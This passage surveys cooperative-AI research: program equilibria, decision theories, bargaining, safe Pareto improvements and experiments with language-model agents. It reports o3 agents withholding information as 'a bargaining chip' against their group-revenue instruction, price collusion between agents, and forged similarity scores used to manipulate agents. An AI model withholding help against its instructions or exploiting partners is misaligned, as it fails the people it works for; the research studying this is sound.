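When two such programs meet, each simulation also has a 1% chance of sharing immediately, so the chain of simulations eventually ends, after 99 on average. The last program in the chain shares, and each earlier program copies the choice of the one it simulated, so both firms share and get 3 each.

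Another program cannot do better against this one. If it shares with probability *p*, the simulating agent shares with probability 0.01 + 0.99*p*. The other firm's expected payoff is therefore

3 × (0.01 + 0.99*p*) + 1 − *p* = 1.03 + 1.97*p*

which is highest when *p* is 1. A program that always withholds gets 1.03, and it costs the simulating agent's firm only 0.01 compared with withholding too. The method also works between programs of different designs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that a simulating program and a proof-based one cooperate with each other, and that neither principal gains by switching. Designers therefore do not all have to agree on one method.

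New problems arise with three or more agents. If each agent simulates each of two others with probability 99%, it starts 1.98 simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.98 more, so the number of simulations can grow without end. An agent can avoid this by simulating one opponent chosen at random, but then it may not know whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three players get 6 each if all cooperate, but the second could get 11 by defecting alone. To deter this, the third player must defect in response and the first must take 3 from the second, which leaves the second with 5. But if the first player simulates only the second and sees it defect, the first cannot tell whether the second started the conflict or was punishing the third.

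Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program randomly choose how many levels of simulation to run. It then gives the programs it simulates a shortened version of the same random sequence, so they run fewer levels and the process must end. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, this method can achieve any payoffs that leave every player strictly better off than the worst the others could force on it. They also proved that without a shared source, programs based on simulation cannot achieve all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

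Rival delivery firms may not want to publish their agents' code, and the agents may not need full access to each other's code to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents that see only a single number showing how similar they are can achieve the same cooperative outcomes as fully transparent agents. It also reports that agents can learn to cooperate this way with simple machine-learning methods.

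Program equilibrium explains why two principals might submit cooperative programs, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that it doesn't explain how an agent should reason once it is running. For example, an agent that others can simulate may not know whether it is in a simulation. In the *trust game*, one player can send $10 to another, the money triples on the way, and the recipient may send some of the $30 back. A selfish recipient would keep it all. But an AI recipient may be in a simulation that the sender is running to decide whether to trust it. It then has a reason to return enough that the sender will trust it in the real game.

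### Playing against a copy

Agents that cannot read each other's code may still know that they are alike. If two delivery firms rent the same language model, for example, each agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that this is a reason to cooperate, even for someone who cares only about their own payoff.

Suppose an agent thinks that the other is an exact copy, certain to make the same choice, with probability *s*. Otherwise the other agent decides independently and shares with probability *p*. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news, so the agent calculates what it should expect if it learns that it has chosen each one:

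- Share: 3*s* + 3*p*(1 − *s*)
- Withhold: 1*s* + (3*p* + 1)(1 − *s*)

Sharing is worth 3*s* − 1 more than withholding, whatever *p* is, so the agent shares if *s* is above 1/3. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes. The agent's choice does not cause the other's, and withholding is worth 1 more than sharing whatever the other has chosen, so an agent using this theory withholds even if *s* is 1.

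The evidential threshold equals the weight at which a Kantian agent starts to share, because the two calculations have the same form. But *s* is a belief, whereas the Kantian weight is a value. An evidential agent can care about nothing but its own firm's money, and unlike a Kantian agent, it stops sharing when it learns that its partner is different.

Causal reasoners reply that the evidential agent mistakes a sign of a good outcome for a way to produce one. The usual answer is that two evidential copies get 3 each, while two causal copies get 1 each. A causal reasoner can accept this and still say that each evidential copy would have done better to withhold, given what the other did.

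Conitzer sees merit in both sides. If two self-driving cars run the same algorithm, each can be sure the other will drive defensively if it does, so driving defensively seems right even from a selfish point of view. But he had earlier argued against evidential decision theory, because in some puzzles about memory loss its followers accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

*Functional decision theory*, a newer proposal, requires an agent to take account of logical links between its own decision and others', such as the link between two runs of one algorithm. It also requires the agent to act as it would have committed itself to act beforehand. Conitzer objects with a case of attempted extortion. A perfect predictor will give an agent $100 if it believes that the agent would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone, equivalent to losing $1,000. The agent learns of this arrangement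 only after the predictor has decided not to pay. The theory requires the agent to cause the disaster anyway, which Conitzer finds unacceptable.

The dispute matters less to a designer who supplies the same agent to both firms. The designer's choice causes both agents' actions, so causal reasoning also favours building agents that share with their copies. If each firm chooses only its own agent and both rent an evidential model, each gets 3. But a firm that secretly replaces its agent with one that always withholds gets 4, or 1 if the other agent notices that it no longer faces a copy. A principal's reason to choose an evidential agent therefore depends on whether the other agent can tell which kind of agent it faces, as it did for the conditional cooperator.

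### How language models reason about similar partners

More capable language models tend to be more favourable to evidential reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues first established this trend in 2025, and Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models act on this kind of reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and gave it a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. With their payoffs, evidential reasoning favours cooperation when similarity is above 50%. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other agent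 as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, but it never cooperated when similarity was 100%. GPT-4o, a much older model, chose more or less at random.

Most of the models that cooperated seem to have done so for selfish reasons, judging by their written reasoning, which nearly always mentioned their own payoff and rarely the total. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of cooperating, three of the five models in the follow-up tests switched to near-full cooperation at similarities of just 10% to 30%, as the calculation predicts. Similarity helped much less with more than two players. One reason, in theory, is that similarity guarantees less as players are added. Kundu and colleagues prove that if every pair of agents is 95% similar, each player's equilibrium payoff can fall short of the best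 matching outcome by at most 5% of the payoff range with two players, but that limit rises to 37% with ten.

Similarity between agents can also be a handicap. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that had information that they were playing copies of themselves did better in games that reward matching, such as the stag hunt. In games where the agents had to choose different actions, they tended to choose the same one, because nothing indicated which agent should take which action.

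A percentage is useful only if it helps predict how the other agent will act in the game at hand. Two delivery agents that run on the same model may have quite different instructions, and agreement on a personality test may not predict whether they will share flood records. Most of the models Kundu and colleagues tested responded in much the same way whether the score supposedly came from moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests. When the score came from random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated if it was 100%.

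The models overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. Kundu and colleagues showed each model another's answers and reasoning on 150 questions from each test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models rated themselves highly similar although their answers often differed. They defected almost every time when given scores based on the actual answers, but cooperated much more often when using their own scores. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use made-up scores to manipulate agents in deployment. For example, a selfish delivery agent with a forged score of 95% could collect its 4 from an evidential partner that would have withheld if it had known the real score.

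## What happens when agents prefer different cooperative outcomes?

Two agents that are both willing to cooperate can still end up with nothing, because they may want to cooperate in different ways. The delivery firms' Prisoner's Dilemma has only one outcome in which both cooperate. Suppose instead that the firms have agreed to pool their records and only need to choose a file format. Format A suits the first firm's software very well, while format B is equally convenient for both. If the agents choose different formats, neither can read the other's files.

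| | Second agent uses A | Second agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent uses A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents using A is a Nash equilibrium, as is both using B. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, but the firms disagree about which is better. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call such a game a *bargaining problem* in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, and these payoffs are their simplest example of a hard one.

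An agent could choose between the formats by using a *welfare function*, a rule that scores an outcome for the whole group. Three common ones give three different answers:

- *Utilitarian* welfare is the sum of the payoffs. It favours A, with 5 against 4.
- *Egalitarian* welfare is the payoff of whoever is worse off. It favours B, with 2 against 1.
- *Nash* welfare multiplies the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. It favours tossing a coin, which gives the firms 3 and 1.5 on average. The product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either format alone.

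All three are impartial, since swapping the firms' names would not change any score. Impartiality rules out some outcomes. If one equilibrium gave the players 15 and 10 and another gave them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function would score the second higher. Impartiality also settles symmetric cases. If A gave the firms 3 and 2 and B gave them 2 and 3, every impartial function would recommend a coin toss. But when the game is asymmetric, reasonable people and the agents they build can still disagree.

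Nash welfare has the advantage of not depending on the units in which each firm measures its payoffs. If the numbers for the second firm's payoffs were doubled, the utilitarian total would be 6 for either format, and the egalitarian rule would switch from B to a coin toss. Nash welfare would still be highest with the coin toss. But it does depend on what each firm would get if talks failed. If the first firm could earn 1 without a deal, Nash welfare would be highest when the firms used A three times out of four.

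### Agents trained separately to be fair

In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers principals who each release a learning agent that acts for them from then on. Choosing an agent is a move in a game between the principals. Ideally, the agents would produce the best outcome according to some welfare function, and no principal would gain by replacing its own agent.

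Many combinations of agents can meet the second condition. Clifton's example is a repeated, lopsided game of *Chicken*, in which each player wants to insist while the other yields, but both do very badly if neither yields. When such a game goes on indefinitely, almost any average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. The players follow a pattern of play that produces those averages and threaten a long punishment for anyone who departs from it.

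One fair pattern in Clifton's game is to take turns, which gives the two players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. Another is to equalise their payoffs, which requires the second player to get its way in twelve rounds for every seven in which the first does. (These figures would fit a game that pays the first and second players 3.5 and −2.5 when the second yields, and 0 and 3.5 when the first yields. Equalising would then give each player an average of about 1.29.) The second player might demand more than either pattern offers, because it can hurt the first player more than the first can hurt it.

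Suppose one team trains the first player's agent to take turns, and another team trains the second player's agent to equalise payoffs. The first agent insists in 19 of every 38 rounds and the second in 24. Both insist in 12 of the 38 rounds, regardless of how the patterns line up. Each agent also sees the other as breaking a fair arrangement, and may start to punish it. Each team could have tested its agent against copies of that agent and found nothing wrong.

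Stastny and colleagues found this kind of failure in experiments. They adapted the method, described earlier, in which an agent compares its partner's moves with those of a cooperative policy. In their version, the designer can train the cooperative policy on any welfare function, not only the sum of payoffs. They compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, the separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the format game and a bargaining version of the Coin Game, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a welfare function, and much worse if they didn't. Opponent-shaping agents, which had no explicit welfare function, settled on different outcomes in different training runs and then failed to coordinate when the researchers paired agents from different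 runs.

The bargaining Coin Game also shows how an agent can mistake a different idea of fairness for selfishness. The two players can collect some coins only together, which brings the highest total reward but favours one of them. A pair that cares about equality would let the less favoured player take some extra coins alone. Stastny and colleagues saw agents punish some of their partner's moves as defection, even though the partner was following an impartial rule.

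They therefore built agents that keep a list of acceptable welfare functions. Before punishing its partner, an agent checks whether the partner's moves fit a different function. If they do, the agent draws again from its own list. In the format game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common.

A flexible agent is easy to exploit, however, because a partner that accepts only one welfare function will get its way. Suppose two flexible agents end up using each format half the time. The firms' choice of agents then looks like this:

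| | Second firm: flexible | Second firm: insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm: flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First firm: insists on A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken between the firms. Each does best by sending a stubborn agent to meet a flexible one, but if both send stubborn agents, both get nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how this could happen by accident. Two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60% of something they both want. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may commit irrevocably before learning that their demands are incompatible.

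### Misjudging a threat

Agents can also clash because they start with different *priors*, the probabilities they assign to claims before seeing further evidence. Standard models of games with private information assume that the players share a prior, but Clifton sees no reason to expect this of agents built by different principals. He illustrates the danger with a threat whose target does not know whether the other side has committed to carrying it out.

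Suppose one delivery firm's agent threatens to publish the other firm's customer list unless it is paid 20. Publication would cost the target 100 and the threatening firm 10 in legal fees. The target should pay if it thinks the probability that the threatening agent is really committed exceeds 0.2 (20/100). An agent that can commit itself will make the threat only if it expects the target to pay. If it believes the target's estimate is 0.3, it commits. But if the target's estimate is actually 0.1, the target refuses and the threatening firm publishes the list. This is the worst outcome for both firms, even though both agents reasoned correctly from what they believed.

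If the two agents had shared a prior of 0.1, the first would not have made the threat, and at a shared prior of 0.3 the target would have paid. A common prior therefore prevents the publication but may not prevent the extortion.

Agents could not reach a common prior just by averaging their reported estimates, because the target would gain by understating its own. Clifton suggests that the principals agree beforehand on how to measure how well an estimate fits the evidence both agents can see. In a dangerous dispute, both agents would then use whichever estimate fits best.

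### The Ultimatum Game objection

*Conceptual problems with utility functions* (2018) argues that disagreements over cooperative outcomes reveal a flaw in the idea of a utility-maximising agent. Its example is the ultimatum game, in which every division of the money is Pareto optimal. The post argues that it is meaningless to ask what two perfectly rational players would do in this game. Real people decide by appealing to fairness, but an agent whose utility function already includes everything it values has no other values to appeal to. The post concludes that human values lie partly in the process of deciding, so a function of outcomes cannot fully capture them.

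A reader replied that a designer can simply include fairness in the utility function, and that the real difficulty is that each player's best strategy depends on the other's. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion includes fairness, but it only narrows the range of divisions the players could agree on. Suppose two players divide $100, each with an envy weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 1/4. The second player would refuse anything below about $33, and the first would prefer no deal to giving away more than about $67. Every division between those limits is a Nash equilibrium if the second player insists on exactly the share it gives them.

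The objection is therefore right that utilities may leave the outcome open, even when they include a concern for fairness. But designers do not have to abandon utility functions to deal with this. They can add a rule for choosing among equilibria, provided that the other side's designers add a compatible one. Clifton lists three ways for principals to arrange this:

1. They build a single agent together, which removes the problem.
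2. They build separate agents but agree on the whole set, including which welfare function the agents maximise and how they punish departures from it.
3. They agree only on a bargaining procedure, and on how to form a common prior, for the disputes that could do the most damage.

The third approach requires the least from rivals. They would still have to agree on a standard of fairness for the procedure, and in the format game the first firm would argue for utilitarian welfare and the second for egalitarian welfare. Either rule would give both firms more than the 0 they get if they fail to agree. The firms may also find it easier to settle on a rule for a hundred future disputes than for one, since neither can tell in advance which rule will favour it more often.

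### Making a clash less costly

Principals who cannot agree on what is fair can still use a safe Pareto improvement, which leaves the agents to bargain as they would have anyway but makes the bad outcomes less bad. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in their earlier work on delegation. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they consider equilibrium selection an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem, and safe Pareto improvements leave it unsolved.

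Their example is the desert that both Aliceland and Bobbesia want. Each country's commission decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. The countries' payoffs, with Aliceland's first, are:

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
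| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is better whatever the other country does. If the parliaments just tell their commissions to do their best, both will raise armies, leaving only the four outcomes at the top left. These form a game of Chicken in which war breaks out if both sides make demands.

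The parliaments can jointly forbid the commissions to raise armies and instruct each commission to treat two rival demands as worth −3. Without armies, rival demands actually leave each country with 1. A parliament could make its commission care about the false figure by basing the commission's pay on it.

| | Countries' payoffs, original instructions | Commissions' utilities, new instructions | Countries' payoffs, new instructions |
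|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Both refrain** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first two columns are identical, so the commissions have no reason to choose differently than before. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and in every other case each country gets what it would have got anyway. Neither parliament has to predict which of these will happen.

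The size of the gain depends on how the commissions play. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions would never have fought, the countries neither gain nor lose.

A ban on armies would not by itself be safe in this sense. If the commissions knew that rival demands were harmless, each would always demand the desert, because demanding it would yield 1 rather than 0 if the other commission also demanded it, and 2 rather than 1 if the other held back. Both countries would then get 1. A parliament that expected to win the desert and get 2 under the original instructions would refuse the ban. The false figure of −3 keeps the commissions as cautious as they were when rival demands were dangerous.

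### What the guarantee assumes

Oesterheld and Conitzer rely on two assumptions about how the representatives play:

- They never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions from the game does not change what they do.
- Once those actions are gone, they play any two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the unit and zero of each player's utilities.

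Game theorists widely accept the first assumption for games played once. It can fail if the representatives play repeatedly or can make commitments of their own. The second is more doubtful, because names and context can affect what people do. Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, which he called a *focal point*. A commission might also be bolder when it is risking its pay than when it is risking a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. The two games would then differ, and the guarantee would not apply.

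The instructions must also be public, binding and conditional on each other. If Aliceland alone gave up its army, Bobbesia could invade and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5. Each parliament therefore tells its commission to follow the new instructions only if the other parliament has given matching ones, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this arrangement can be a program equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its own instructions.

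Sometimes only one side needs to change its agent. A designer can give an agent a *surrogate goal*, which is a new goal meant to draw threats away from what really matters. The delivery firm whose customer list was threatened could build an agent that treats the deletion of a worthless file as slightly worse than publication of the list, a loss of 101 instead of 100. An extortionist then does better to threaten the file. The agent pays in almost the same circumstances as before, but if it refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the firm loses only the worthless file.

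Developers might unintentionally prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule that a system may never change its own values without human approval. The rule is meant to keep the system safe, but it would also prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in a crisis where it could not reach any human.

### Would each side agree?

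The parliaments in the desert example do not assign probabilities to what their commissions will do. A principal that does assign such probabilities may worry that accepting a safe Pareto improvement would weaken its bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies such principals in a setting where each submits a program that can read the other program's code.

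In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting by each naming a time slot. If they name different slots, the meeting does not take place and both principals get 0. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second. Slot 2 reverses those payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

Each principal thinks the other's program will probably give way to one that always insists on a particular slot, so each submits a program that insists on its own favourite, and no meeting takes place. Reading each other's code does not help, because neither program has instructions for resolving the clash.

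DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step. Each program first works out what the two original programs would do together. If the result is wasteful, each names a set of outcomes it would accept that are better for both. If the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome that is in both sets. Otherwise, they keep their original choices. Here both could accept slot 3, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

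Their main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, principals will use programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff across all Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 each. In the format game, it would be 2 for the first firm and 1 for the second, whereas a clash would give both nothing.

Offering this fallback doesn't reward stubbornness, because the other side gets no more from it than from giving in completely. The second principal gets 1 from slot 3, the same as from agreeing to slot 1. A more generous fallback could give the second principal a reason to hold out. The theorem guarantees only this minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that principals with some beliefs will not improve on it.

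The result requires each principal to be certain that the other's program will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that the principals submit their programs independently and that the programs can read each other's code exactly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers work, lists these as assumptions it wants to relax or understand better. It also worries that an agent might demand 60% instead of 50% because it knows that a clash will now do less harm. Its partner would then be better off refusing the improvement. To reassure the partner, the agent would have to show that it makes the same demands whether or not the partner takes part.

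### Promises that others can check

An outsider would find it hard to confirm that a commission really treats a harmless clash as a disaster, especially if the people deciding will live with the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for improvements based on promises that anyone can check afterwards by watching what the players do.

In one example, two countries dispute part of a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the disputed part by announcement or by sending its navy. Before they act, the countries play a *token game*. Each secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery for each combination, and the papers have no other effect.

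| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| **Only the first sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Only the second sends its navy** | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Both send their navies** | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the last column is 0.6 times the original payoff, plus 2, so the countries should play the token game as they would play the original. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an equal chance of war and joint control.) Both countries do at least as well as in the original game in every row, even though war remains possible.

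The extra value comes from both countries claiming the whole passage, including each other's waters, which neither would normally do. If only one did so, international outrage would leave it much worse off. But if both did and only one sent its navy, they would get 8 and −1, for a total of 7, which is more than they could otherwise reach. When only the first country writes "navy", the lottery gives it the 8 with probability 2/3 and gives the second country the 8 with probability 1/3, so on average the first gets 5 and the second gets 2.

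The countries can play the token game themselves, without representatives or altered utilities. A court could enforce the promises, or a country that broke one could lose its reputation. Everyone also has to trust the lottery, which the countries could run with public random numbers.

### How often a safe improvement exists

The desert and the sea passage are convenient examples because each has unused options that happen to offer something better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested how common such games are. They generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. Each player had between three and nine actions, with 50,000 games of each size. They then checked whether a safe Pareto improvement existed for different kinds of promise:

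| What the players can promise | Games with an improvement |
|---|---|
| **To give representatives altered utilities and fewer actions** | 6.4% |
| **To carry out one agreed outcome or lottery** | 7.5% |
| **To follow a token game** | 9.0% |
| **To follow a token game and destroy some of their own payoff** | 10.6% |
| **To follow a token game and pay each other** | 46.3% |

The original method, with altered utilities, works in about 1 in 16 games. It requires a set of unused outcomes that match the whole pattern of the original game and are at least as good for both players in every case. Payments help so much because the players then need only a large enough total, which they can divide to reproduce the pattern.

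The 46.3% looks less impressive because token games with payments often offered an improvement that could help only one player. This happened in 33% of all games, while both players could gain in about 13%. When only one player could gain, the other would be no worse off, but would have little reason to sign and might hold out for a share.

Even when two agents can both gain, they may prefer different improvements. This *selection problem* arose in 8.4% of all games when players could use token games with payments, but in only 0.2% with altered utilities alone. Payments create more opportunities to improve on a clash, but also more disagreement over which improvement to choose. The games had random payoffs, unlike real disputes, so the percentages are useful for comparing these methods but not for estimating how often rival firms or countries could use them.

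Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a method that works in nearly every game if an outsider is willing to bet on the result. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, the players get 5 and 1 if only one yields, 3 each if both yield, and −9 each if both insist. Before playing, they sell an investor a contract that pays 24 if both choose to insist. If that happens, they both yield instead, collect a total of 6, and pay the investor 24. This leaves each with −9, the same as if both had insisted without the contract, so they have the same reasons as before to avoid choosing to insist.

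If each player insists with probability 1/6, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the contract has an expected value of 24/36, or about 0.67. The players can split whatever the investor pays for it, so both gain however the game turns out. Only the investor needs to estimate how likely they are to clash. But the players must be able to pay the investor, because with real money at stake, two agents that both insisted would owe four times what their deal was worth.

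## Do language-model agents cooperate when given cooperative aims?

The agents in these models choose exactly according to their utility functions, but a designer can't directly give a language model a utility function. The designer can instead train it on examples, describe the aim in its instructions, or set up the situation so that cooperating benefits the agent. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on language models that newer ones have since replaced.

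### Training on a utility function

Tennant and colleagues (2024) rewarded language models for moral choices in games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with different rewards for utilitarian and duty-based ethics. The models applied what they had learned to similar games. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) consider this weak evidence that the models learned a general principle, because the training was long and the new games closely resembled the old ones.

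Lu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o, one selfish and one Kantian, using worked examples instead of rewards. They started from the August 2024 release, which is now long out of date. Before this training, the model cooperated far more often than people do, and its choices barely changed with the payoffs. Instructions describing it as selfish or as partly Kantian made little difference, and it cooperated at high rates under both.

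The training games were Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Agents had to state their choices for both roles. For each version, the researchers generated 400 games with different payoffs and calculated the best strategy under the chosen utility function, assuming that other players cooperate about as often as people did in an experiment. The Kantian version had a *k* of 1/2. In at least 80% of the examples, the best strategy differed from the one that other kinds of agent, such as an altruist, would choose, which made it harder for the model to learn the wrong preference.

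Lu and colleagues then ran each version 50 times on six games with set payoffs:

| | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates when moving first** | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| **Cooperates after the other has cooperated** | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Cooperates after the other has defected** | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The two versions clearly differ, but neither follows its utility function closely. The selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, even though it predicted that the second player would cooperate about half the time whether it cooperated or defected. Based on those predictions, cooperating in one game was worth 27.5 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples included too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice.

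The Kantian version made subtler mistakes. In one game, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a player who exploited a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. If everyone exploited cooperators, each player would average 50 over the two roles, which is more than 45, so even a fully Kantian agent should exploit them. The Kantian version still cooperated with cooperators 32% of the time, but that rate was low enough to suggest it had learned something about the reasoning.

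In another game, the payoff for mutual cooperation was 55 instead of 45. The agent expected 90% of first movers to cooperate, and it had an even chance of moving second. Exploiting cooperators would raise its own expected payoff by 1/2 × 0.9 × 35 = 15.75, but if everyone did the same, each would lose 5. With equal weight on the two considerations, exploiting scores higher under the formula, but the Kantian version cooperated every time.

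Training on one game did not reliably carry over to others. In an ultimatum game where the other player offered 15 points and kept 85, refusing left each player with 10. The selfish version always refused and the Kantian version nearly always did, although a selfish agent should accept and, according to Lu and colleagues, so should a Kantian one. The versions did differ sensibly when asked about buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The selfish version rated its willingness to buy at 20 out of 100 with a relative in the car and 87.5 with a coworker, while the Kantian version's rating was about 66 in both cases.

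The researchers also had pairs of agents set prices as rival sellers for 300 rounds. Each item cost 1 to supply. Two selfish sellers in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, which encourages collusion. The other told the agents to explore and pointed out that undercutting a rival brings in more sales. These were the average prices over the last 20 rounds:

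| | Prompt that encouraged collusion | Prompt that encouraged competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Two original GPT-4o agents** | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| **Two selfish agents** | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| **Two Kantian agents** | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| **Selfish agent facing a Kantian one** | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| **Kantian agent facing a selfish one** | 1.68 | 1.49 |

The Kantian pair charged the least under both prompts. Its prices also changed less between prompts than those of the other two pairs of identical agents, though prices changed slightly less still when a selfish agent faced a Kantian one. The low prices are good for buyers, but the Kantian formula doesn't explain them. If two agents with a *k* of 1/2 imagined only the two sellers acting alike, each would charge about 1.71 in a single round. Lower prices would make sense if the agents also imagined being buyers, but they weren't trained to do that. Most of these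 results come from only three runs per pairing, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Lu and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. It shows that a few hundred examples can change a model's habits substantially, but a designer could not rely on the resulting agent to apply its utility function correctly in a new situation.

### Telling agents to help the group

Instructing agents to cooperate takes much less effort than training them to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents would follow an instruction to help the group when they lost nothing by helping. Ten agents running on the same model had 20 rounds to complete tasks. Each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held, and a public directory listed which agent held each piece. Agents could request pieces and send copies as often as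 they liked. Each completed task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

Sending information did not change the sender's own revenue but could raise the group's. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the "instruction-utility gap". Even a selfish agent would have no direct reason to withhold information, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agent that followed its instructions would always help.

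A simple program that requested everything it needed, answered every request and submitted its work promptly completed 204 tasks. The language models averaged between 12 and 161. To find out whether the weaker teams were unwilling to help or unable to organise the work, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the agents had to decide whether to answer them. When software answered all the requests, the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks. The results, as a percentage of the program's 204 tasks, were:

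| | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work almost perfectly when it didn't need answers from other copies of itself, so its main problem seems to have been that the copies withheld them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests readily but was bad at asking for information and finishing tasks.

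The test separates the two causes less clearly for o3-mini. Without automation, its agents answered about 95% of requests, yet automating the requests lowered their score from 50% to 17%. Yadav and colleagues count the drop as a failure to cooperate, but receiving so many automatic requests may also have changed how the agents behaved.

The private notes agents wrote before acting support the explanation for o3. In about 39% of its notes, o3 discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. The game had no market, but o3 and GPT-5-mini acted as if it did, and the whole group lost revenue as a result.

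More capable models did not generally cooperate less. Across the eight models, all of which now have successors, general ability had almost no relation to the number of tasks completed.

Yadav and colleagues then tried two ways of narrowing the gap. The first was to tell agents explicitly to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as possible. This roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. The second was to pay the sender $1,000 for each piece shared. This nearly tripled o3's output, although o3 still completed only about half as many tasks as the simple program. The small payment therefore raised o3's output more than the explicit instructions did, even though the original instruction had already made sharing the right choice.

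The rule's success is less useful in an open-ended setting. Yadav and colleagues could write the rule because they had designed the game and knew the best actions. The payment also required knowing which action to reward. The payment worked safely here because the software ignored duplicate messages, so agents could not earn money by sending the same piece repeatedly.

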